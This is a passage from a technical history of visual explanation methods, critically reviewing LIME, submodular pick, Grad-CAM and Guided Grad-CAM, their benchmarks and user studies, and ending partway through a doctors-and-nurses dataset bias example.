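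Removing one patch at a time gives a very different result. The output stays at 0.9 when only the head or only the body is missing, so both patches get a score of zero, as if the cat did not matter. The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid across their photographs has this weakness whenever the model has a second piece of evidence it can use instead. LIME avoids it because some of its samples lack both patches.

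What the surrogate misses is how the patches work together. Compare the model above with one that needs both patches and with one in which each patch adds 0.4 independently:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches needed | Each adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with one visible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither visible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
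| LIME's weight for each patch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Intercept | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance explained | 2/3 | 2/3 | all |
| Fall in output when one patch disappears | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A heatmap shows only the weights, so it looks the same for all three models. But someone who wanted to know what happens when a hand covers the cat's head would need a different answer for each model. The variance explained shows that something is wrong with the first two surrogates, but not what is wrong. A decision tree with two questions would reproduce any of the three models exactly. LIME's general form allows trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues left them for later work.

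Weighting by distance helps a little. If $D^2$ is the number of hidden patches and $\sigma = 1$, the four versions have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14. Each patch then gets 0.22 where either is enough, 0.58 where the model needs both, and 0.4 where they act independently. As $\sigma$ shrinks, these values approach 0, 0.8 and 0.4, the results of removing one patch at a time. A narrow vicinity thus brings back the problem that LIME's random samples had solved, and a wide one hides the difference between the models. Nothing in the example makes one width correct. (SHAP, a method from 2017, takes its weights from a set of axioms instead.)

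In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination is positive. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) returned to the example and warned that a reader who applied this explanation to another sentence might expect "not" to be positive there too, which it wasn't. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already pointed out that an explanation can be locally faithful without showing where its local region ends.

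Their remedy was a different kind of explanation, the anchor, which is a rule such as "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the prediction is positive" that must hold for at least a chosen share of altered inputs, usually 95%. For a photograph of a zebra, the anchor was a set of superpixels. When Ribeiro and colleagues kept these and replaced the rest with another random image, the network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The anchor included neither all four legs nor the head. An anchor makes clear where it applies, but it does not rank the parts of the input or show which ones count against the class.

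### LIME and class discrimination

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, using the same altered photographs but the network's probabilities for that class. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph containing a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. With $K = 10$, LIME selected a different set of superpixels for each class. The set for "electric guitar", the incorrect top prediction, included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the network's mistake was reasonable.

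*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an introduction for a wider audience, has a stranger example. Inception's top answers for a picture of a tree frog holding a heart were "tree frog", "pool table" and "balloon". LIME showed that the frog's hands and eyes raised the probability of "pool table". It did not show why, but Ribeiro and colleagues guess that it is because they look like billiard balls on a green background.

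Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did not measure class discrimination, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it from LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for the separate models. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1 in every altered photograph, and LIME gives every superpixel a weight of zero when a model's output is always 1. So if LIME keeps all superpixels in the fit, each superpixel's weights across all the classes must add up to zero, and no superpixel can count in favour of every class. LIME therefore could not produce the drawing of both animals that Guided Backpropagation produced for every class.

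Because LIME uses probabilities, it can also count the guitar as evidence against "Labrador" when the guitar is only evidence for other classes. Hiding the guitar lowers the scores of the two guitar classes, and that alone raises the probability of "Labrador". Ribeiro and colleagues' pictures don't show this effect because they display only superpixels with positive weights.

### LIME and resolution

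LIME cannot mark anything smaller than a superpixel. If the cat's flank is one superpixel, the explanation cannot separate the stripes from the fur between them. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's examples, the photograph has 72 superpixels, fewer than the 196 cells of a 14 × 14 CAM heatmap. LIME's explanations look sharper than CAM's because superpixels follow the edges in the photograph. But the segmentation program draws the superpixel boundaries before LIME runs the model, so a crisp outline around the cat's ear is no evidence that the model used the ear's shape.

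Smaller superpixels would give more detail, but they make the fit harder. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels and all samples count equally, each of these superpixels gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The weight is 0.5 for two superpixels but only 0.06 for five, although hiding any one of the five would still switch the detector off. It is so small because all five are visible together in only one sample out of 32. All ten superpixels of a larger shape would be visible together in about one of the default 1,000 samples, and the signal would be hard to distinguish from noise. The formula matched their results from running LIME on a handwritten digit.

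### LIME and measurable fidelity

LIME can report how well its explanation fits. According to the lime package's documentation, the fitting routine returns the share of variance that the surrogate explains (R²) and the surrogate's output for the original input. In the two-patch example these would be 2/3 and 1.1. None of the gradient methods before 2016 came with such a measure of fit. It is easy to overlook, though, because the usual picture of highlighted superpixels does not include it. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues themselves criticised LIME's explanations for giving "no indication of how faithful they are".

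A good fit means that the surrogate's outputs closely match the model's on altered inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured the same kind of agreement for their trees, but LIME's altered inputs make it more informative. Agreement on the training photographs of wolves and huskies could not distinguish a rule about the animal from a rule about snow, but LIME can because it paints over the snow in some samples and the animal in others. It cannot rule out that the model reacts to the painted patches themselves, which look like nothing in its training data.

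The mismatch in the example, where the surrogate outputs 1.1 and the model 0.9, also reflects a general problem with LIME. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the input it is explaining. They developed linear explanations that must match the model exactly at that input. LIME, without this constraint, sometimes fit the samples more closely on average. But Koriche and colleagues also measured how much the model's output varies among inputs that a surrogate scores the same as the original. It consistently varied less with their explanations than with LIME's. This test is closer to what a reader needs when applying an explanation to a new case.

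### Limits that the authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues noted that some model behaviour cannot be explained with superpixels. They imagined a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph and remains elsewhere when one superpixel is painted over, so no selection of superpixels can express the rule.

A linear surrogate may also be unable to explain a prediction faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing the user an estimate of how well the surrogate fits, and perhaps using that estimate to choose between linear surrogates and other types. They did neither in their experiments because they found that linear explanations worked quite well for the models they tried.

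LIME was also slow because it has to run the model on every altered input. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. A plain gradient takes one backward pass. Faster hardware has mostly removed this objection. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) measured an average of 4.4 seconds per photograph for LIME with default settings, using a later version of Inception and a modern graphics processor.

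Other problems emerged later, including explanations that change with the segmentation or from one run to the next. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited LIME. In *Which LIME Should I Trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort the published criticisms and fixes into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency.

### Choosing representative predictions

To give a view of the whole model, LIME has to decide which predictions a user should see. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that the user has time for $B$ explanations. They first compute an explanation for every document in a collection and give each word $j$ an importance

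$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$. A word that matters in many explanations has a high importance. A set of explanations covers a word if at least one of them uses it, and the aim is to find the $B$ explanations that cover the greatest total importance.

Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large collections, so the algorithm adds one explanation at a time, always choosing the one that contributes the most importance not yet covered. It therefore skips explanations that repeat words the user has already seen. A known theorem guarantees that the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. This procedure, which Ribeiro and colleagues call "submodular pick", works for text because the same word can occur in many documents. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to apply it to images,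 where the superpixels of one photograph don't correspond to those of another.

### Tests with simple models and simulated users

To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to separate positive from negative product reviews in two collections of 2,000 reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They restricted these models to at most ten words per review so that they would know exactly which words each model used. LIME then explained each test prediction with ten words. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both collections.

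One rival method was greedy, repeatedly removing the word that contributed most to the prediction. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output, as in the two-patch problem.

This was better evidence than anything available for heatmaps in 2015, because the right answer did not depend on anyone's judgement. But the test involved no images or deep networks. The models were small, and logistic regression is close to the kind of linear model that LIME fits. Recall also does not measure false alarms. If a model had used only four words in a review, LIME could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

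Two further experiments simulated the user. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as trustworthy if it stayed the same when these words were removed, and the simulated user had to judge this from the explanation alone. LIME led to better judgements than the other methods for all four types of classifier they tried, including random forests that used word embeddings.

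In the other experiment, they added ten artificial features that were related to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user who distrusted the artificial features had to pick the better forest from a limited number of explanations. Across 800 runs, the user picked correctly most often with LIME and submodular pick. Both experiments assume a user who recognises every bad feature on sight, so they show how useful the explanations could be but don't test how people use them.

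### Tests with people

For a study with real users, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussions in which many words are accidentally associated with one class. "Posting", a word from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages, and the other from a version from which the researchers had removed many of these words. To test both classifiers on text from outside the collection, they gathered 819 web pages on each subject.

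| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone going by test accuracy would choose the original classifier, which is only slightly better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both classifiers side by side to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw at most six documents, with six highlighted words each, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 workers and combined either LIME or greedy explanations with either random or submodular selection of documents.

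Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions. LIME did better than greedy explanations, and submodular pick did much better than random selection. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the study does not measure how much the explanations helped beyond reading the messages alone.

Other workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for all three. Accuracy improved considerably on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words over the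 three rounds, compared with 157 with random selection, and the classifiers improved more.

The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the snow classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

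| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large and in the right direction, since the classifier did rely on snow. However, no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow, and some of the others might have done so on a second look or taken the repeated question as a hint. The case also suited LIME unusually well, because snow fills large, even patches that a segmentation program separates easily, and a single cue decided the prediction. A classifier that relied on the texture of the fur, or on two cues that were each sufficient alone, would have been a harder test.

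## 2016–2017: Grad-CAM and the demands for class discrimination and resolution

LIME treats a network as a black box, so it must run it a thousand times or more for one explanation. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which appeared eight months after LIME, requires access to the network's internals but takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues set two criteria for a good visual explanation. It should be class-discriminative, meaning that it locates the category in the image, and it should have high resolution. They also tested faithfulness, though it was not one of their criteria. CAM already located categories fairly well, but using it with VGG-16 required rebuilding and retraining the network. Grad-CAM produces the same kind of heatmap from the unmodified network, and Guided Grad-CAM, a second method from the same paper, tries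 to add the fine detail that the heatmap lacks.

### From gradients to a heatmap

CAM takes its weights from the layer that connects the averaged feature maps to the class scores. VGG-16 has no such layer, because three fully connected layers lie between its last feature maps and the scores. Grad-CAM uses gradients to get a weight for each feature map:

1. It runs the network on the photograph and picks the score $S_c$ of the class in question, before softmax.
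2. It runs a backward pass from this score and stops at the last convolutional layer. This gives a slope for every cell of every feature map.
3. It averages the slopes over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, which gives the map's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

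$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues applied a final ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class. They expected cells with negative values to belong mostly to other categories in the photograph.

Grad-CAM's weights linearly approximate the layers above the feature maps, much as LIME's weights approximate the whole network. LIME fits its weights to the network's outputs on copies of the photograph with many patches missing, whereas Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients at the original photograph. Grad-CAM's weights therefore describe the effect of very small changes to the feature maps, and the method doesn't check whether they also hold for large ones.

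### An example with two feature maps

Take a 2 × 2 grid with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. One filter responds mainly to the cat's stripes and another mainly to the dog's muzzle:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the slopes of the "cat" score are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four cells of $A^1$, and −0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5 in those of $A^2$. Their averages give the weights 0.5 and −0.3, and the heatmap for "cat" is

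$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the weights for "dog" are −0.2 and 0.6, its heatmap is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -0.2 \\ 0.6 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both calculations use the same feature maps, so the difference between the heatmaps comes entirely from the weights. Different weights allow the method to discriminate between classes but do not guarantee that it will. For example, if a third filter responded to fur and had a large positive weight for both classes, both animals would appear in both heatmaps.

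The ReLU removed the values −0.3 and −1.5 from the "cat" heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues found a use for such values in what they call counterfactual explanations. Reversing the sign of every slope before averaging gives the weights −0.5 and 0.3, and the heatmap becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map marks the dog. Removing whatever is in the marked region should make the network more confident that the photograph shows a cat.

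### CAM as a special case

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Raising one cell of map $k$ by one unit raises the map's average by $1/Z$, and therefore the score by $w^c_k/Z$. This slope is the same in every cell, so the average slope is the same number too:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\,M_c$$

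Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's heatmap is CAM's heatmap $M_c$ divided by the number of cells. In the earlier CAM example, which had a grid of four cells, the "tiger cat" weights 3 and −1 would become 0.75 and −0.25, and the heatmap values 12 and −8 would become 3 and −2. The division makes no visible difference, because software scales a heatmap to its own maximum before displaying it. The only real difference between the methods on such a network is the ReLU, which turns the −2 into zero.

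Averaging the slopes loses nothing here because they are all equal. In VGG-16 they differ from cell to cell, so the average discards the information about where a filter's response mattered. Several later variants try to fix this. Yamauchi (2024) describes the problem as a lack of spatial sensitivity, which makes Grad-CAM unsuitable for explaining object detectors because they need a separate heatmap for each object.

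### Why the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because, among the layers that preserve spatial positions, its filters respond to the most meaningful patterns.

Grad-CAM's "tiger cat" heatmaps for VGG-16 and AlexNet became steadily worse when they were computed from earlier layers. In a 200-layer residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog from the last group of layers but failed in earlier groups with finer grids. One can't get more detail simply by choosing an earlier layer, because although the grid is finer, the filters respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

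If the cat's stripes are eight pixels wide, the 16 × 16 pixel block under one cell contains a stripe and the fur next to it, and Grad-CAM gives both the same score. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the heatmap with bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.

Grad-CAM had visible failures when it was used to train a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object class. The training method starts from rough object locations, which its inventors had taken from CAM. Replacing these with Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary VGG-16 raised the score from 44.6 to 49.6 on a scale that measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is a perfect match. But the network sometimes missed bicycles, probably because their frames are too thin for the coarse 14 × 14 grid. In a photograph of two people,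 it found only the faces, not the clothes, perhaps because faces are the most distinctive part of a person.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation has the opposite problem, since its images show the stripes clearly but also show the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation image. The product is bright only where both are bright. Replacing Guided Backpropagation with Deconvolution gave similar results but left artefacts.

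Consider four pixels, two on the cat and two on the dog, with invented values:

| | Cat's stripe | Fur between stripes | Edge of dog's muzzle | Dog's smooth flank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, either class | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM for "cat" | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM for "dog" | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

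The result is both class-discriminative and high-resolution, as Selvaraju and colleagues wanted. For "tiger cat", the image shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. The researchers concluded that it reveals why the network chose this particular kind of cat.

That conclusion goes too far, because each quality comes from a different factor. Grad-CAM supplies all the class discrimination, at a scale of 16 pixels or more, and Guided Backpropagation supplies all the fine detail, which is almost the same for every class. If one asked for "Persian cat" instead and Grad-CAM again marked the cat, Guided Grad-CAM would show the same crisp stripes, although most Persian cats have none. The stripes appear because they are sharp edges in the region Grad-CAM marked, and the image would look much the same if the network had used only the shape of the head within that region.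 Tests published in 2018 strengthened this doubt, because Guided Grad-CAM images changed little when random numbers replaced the weights of a network's upper layers.

### Locating objects in ImageNet photographs

For ImageNet's localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes for three unmodified networks. They used the procedure from the CAM experiments but set the threshold at 15% of the heatmap's maximum instead of 20%.

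Zhang and colleagues had published one competing method, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), two months earlier. It starts with a probability of 1 at the output for a class and divides it among the neurons of each layer below, following only positive connections and giving more to neurons with strong responses. It also subtracts a second signal for "not this class", as in the experiment on deconvolution.

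The table combines these results with those Zhou and colleagues had published for CAM and the plain gradient. All figures are percentage error rates.

| Network | Method | Top answer only | Top five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| VGG-16 | c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| VGG-16, rebuilt | CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| AlexNet | Plain gradient | 65.17 | 52.64 |
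| AlexNet | c-MWP | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 68.3 | 56.6 |
| AlexNet, rebuilt | CAM | 67.19 | 52.16 |
| GoogLeNet | Grad-CAM or CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt | CAM | 56.40 | 43.00 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's localisation error was 0.69 percentage points lower than CAM's for the top answer and 1.27 points higher for the top five. Even the small top-answer advantage probably owes more to the networks' classification accuracy than to the heatmaps. The original VGG-16 named the wrong class for 30.38% of photographs and the version rebuilt for CAM for 33.40%, and every wrong class counts as a localisation error. Among correctly classified photographs, Grad-CAM's box was correct in 62.5% of cases (43.49 out of 69.62) and CAM's in 64.3% (42.80 out of 66.60). Grad-CAM therefore did not locate objects better than CAM, but it usefully located them about as well without any retraining.

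The other rows are less favourable to Grad-CAM. On AlexNet, it did worse than the plain gradient, which it had clearly beaten on VGG-16. On the unmodified GoogLeNet, its errors were identical to CAM's, as expected from the derivation. Its large win over c-MWP means little, since Zhang and colleagues had already reported that c-MWP draws boxes poorly because it usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object. Their version without the subtraction drew much better boxes.

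### What the localisation score rewards

Selvaraju and colleagues also changed individual steps of Grad-CAM and again measured the error on the top answer. This time they ran the network once on each photograph instead of on ten crops, so the errors are slightly higher.

| Version | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Largest slope instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Absolute values of the slopes | 58.19 |
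| No final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Guided Backpropagation's rule in the backward pass | 59.14 |
| Deconvolution's rule in the backward pass | 83.95 |

Two of the changes reduced the localisation error, but Selvaraju and colleagues rightly rejected both. Using absolute values made the heatmaps look worse, and using Guided Backpropagation's rule made them less specific to the class. The error did not reflect this because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so a heatmap that marks every object will usually mark the right one. Localisation error on ImageNet is therefore a weak test of class discrimination, even though Selvaraju and colleagues defined class discrimination in terms of localisation.

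It is odd that leaving out the ReLU changes the boxes so much, since a threshold at 15% of the maximum removes negative values anyway. The software probably rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. In the "cat" example without the ReLU, rescaling turns −1.5 into 0 and 2 into 1. A cell with no evidence would then have a value of 0.43, far above the threshold, and the box would be much too large.

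### The pointing game

The pointing game tests class discrimination more directly. The tester names a class present in the photograph and checks whether the heatmap's brightest point lies on an object of that class. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. It does not take into account whether the network classified the photograph correctly or how much of the object the heatmap covers.

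Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection and 40,137 from COCO, which has 80 categories and often several in one photograph. Points up to 15 pixels outside an object still counted as hits, to be fair to CAM, whose heatmaps were only seven cells across on the shorter side. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and always pointing there scored 69.5% on PASCAL and 27.7% on COCO. A method that scored 75% on PASCAL would be only 5.5 points better than that, so Zhang and colleagues also reported separate scores for the hard photographs, in which the objects of the named class covered less than a quarter of the image.

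Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the pointing game tests only classes present in the image. A method could highlight a zebra for "bird" in a photograph without birds without lowering its score. Their version uses heatmaps for the network's top five predictions. A method can reject a prediction if the maximum value in that prediction's heatmap is below a threshold, and a correct rejection counts as a hit. Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

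Grad-CAM would probably have lost to c-MWP under the original rules. The main text names GoogLeNet as the network for this test (an appendix names VGG-16), and on GoogLeNet the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and CAM peak in the same place. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on COCO with GoogLeNet, CAM scored 41.6% and c-MWP 53.8%. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from the rejections. Its values depend on how strongly the feature maps respond, so a heatmap for an absent class will often be faint. In c-MWP the signal always starts at 1, however low the class score is, so the height of its maximum is a poor guide to whether the class is present. Rejecting absent classes is part of class discrimination, but Grad-CAM's 70.58% does not mean that it points at the right object more often than c-MWP.

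### Tests with online workers

The 43 online workers who were asked to name the category in Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution images also judged versions of both multiplied by Grad-CAM. The test covered 90 pairs of a photograph and a category, and each pair received nine answers for each of the four methods. Selvaraju and colleagues explain in a short workshop version of the paper that the workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph without seeing it.

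With Guided Grad-CAM, 61.23% of the answers were right, compared with 44.44% for Guided Backpropagation. Multiplying deconvolution images by Grad-CAM also helped. Early versions of the paper report an increase from 53.33% to 61.23%, but the second number is the same as the one for Guided Grad-CAM and looks like a copying error. The journal version gives 60.37%.

Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class. But 61.23% is only 11 points better than guessing, and an image that showed only one of the two animals should have made the task easy. The 17-point gain over Guided Backpropagation also looks larger because that method did worse than guessing. If its images are nearly the same for both classes, they should lead to about 50% correct answers, so the shortfall of five or six points is probably due to chance or the particular pairs in the test.

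A second study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL photographs, with a mean average precision (the standard measure) of 79.09 against 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. They showed 54 workers one explanation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average score was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

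So workers favoured the better network with either method, and Grad-CAM added about a quarter of a point. The high score for Guided Backpropagation is a reason for caution, because its images contain so little information about the class. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its images looked cleaner. If so, they were judging plausibility, and that judgement would fail for a network that produces attractive images but bad predictions.

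Neither study tested resolution. A worker can tell a cat from a dog from a rough outline, and drawing boxes or pointing at an object takes even less detail. The evidence that Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail is useful consists of example images.

### Agreement with occlusion

For faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues followed Ribeiro and colleagues in asking only for local fidelity, and compared each heatmap with an occlusion map as the reference. Their measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put all locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the averages over 2,510 PASCAL photographs:

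| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all earlier methods. The ranking supports this, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. Squared, it means that the order of locations in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The ReLU may explain part of the gap, because it sets all locations with negative evidence to zero, while occlusion still ranks them. The result shows that Grad-CAM is somewhat closer to occlusion than the alternatives, but not that it is faithful.

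Occlusion is also an imperfect reference. It gives a score of zero to two patches that are each sufficient on their own, as in the example with the cat's head and body, so a map that correlated perfectly with it would reproduce that mistake. Its results also depend on the size of the covering square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because it was "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance", which is a judgment about how the map looks rather than how the network works. A square of 35 × 35 pixels covers almost five cells of Grad-CAM's grid. If they also used this size for the correlations, the reference was far too coarse to confirm any detail as small as a stripe, and Guided Grad-CAM's tiny lead over Grad-CAM is no evidence that its detail is faithful.

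The paper assumes that a more faithful explanation is typically harder to interpret. Its results do not show this, since Guided Grad-CAM did better than Guided Backpropagation in both the workers' evaluations and the occlusion test. Whether greater faithfulness must reduce interpretability is a separate question, which later work treats more rigorously.

### Captions and questions

Grad-CAM's backward pass can start from any differentiable function of the feature maps, so unlike CAM, it also works for networks that do more than classify. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an image-captioning model, starting the backward pass from the log probability of the whole caption. In one photograph, the heatmap covered a man and a pizza but not a woman nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

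Selvaraju and colleagues also explained networks that answer questions about photographs. Asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, one network could answer "red", "yellow" or "yellow and red". The heatmap for "red" covered the red lower part, the one for "yellow" covered the cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. In another case, a network based on AlexNet correctly answered that a player was hitting a tennis ball, but its heatmap did not mark the ball. They took this as a sign that the network had guessed from the context, which would make it risky to use.

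On this task, the correlation with occlusion was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation, both more than twice as high as for the PASCAL classifiers. Grad-CAM again scored higher, but the correlations changed so much between tasks that it is hard to say what level counts as good. Grad-CAM's correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136, over 1,374 question-image pairs. Because this comparison measures plausibility, the low figure is not evidence against faithfulness.

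A test on single words was less encouraging. For words such as "child" or "man" in captions of 1,000 COCO photographs, the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the right object 30.0% of the time. In a somewhat different experiment on COCO by Zhang and colleagues, always pointing at the centre of the image had scored 27.7%.

Because every feature map has its own weight, Grad-CAM can also explain a prediction in words. Selvaraju and colleagues used an existing method to name filters after the things they respond to, then listed the five with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For a photograph of a bookshop, the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road" and "car". The list includes evidence against the class, which the heatmap leaves out.

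### A cat in an "airliner"

An adversarial image is a photograph with tiny changes, invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat and dog photograph until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" to $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for these two classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues called this robustness to adversarial noise.

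One could equally call it a failure of faithfulness, because the network assigns almost no probability to a cat, yet the explanation marks one. It is hard to see how a heatmap explains a prediction if it stays the same when the prediction changes completely.

The right reading depends on what happened to the scores. Grad-CAM explains the score for "tiger cat", not the probability. A probability of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ means that this score was about 37 below the one for "airliner". The changes to the photograph could have produced that gap by raising the "airliner" score and leaving the evidence for the cat intact, in which case the heatmap was faithful to the score it explained. Alternatively, the changes could have destroyed almost all the evidence for the cat. If the stripe responses in the example shrank to a hundredth of their size, the heatmap would contain 0.02 and 0.005 instead of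 2 and 0.5, but it would look the same after scaling for display. The paper gives only the probabilities, so its pictures are compatible with both readings. A Grad-CAM picture for a class should therefore come with the class's score and the heatmap's unscaled maximum.

In the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues added heatmaps for the network's top two answers, "airliner" and "space shuttle". Both heatmaps seemed to mark the background, which fits the idea that the network's evidence for these classes was there. A simple test would have been to cover the background and check whether "airliner" was still the top answer.

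### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a dataset. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other search results but was right only 82% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

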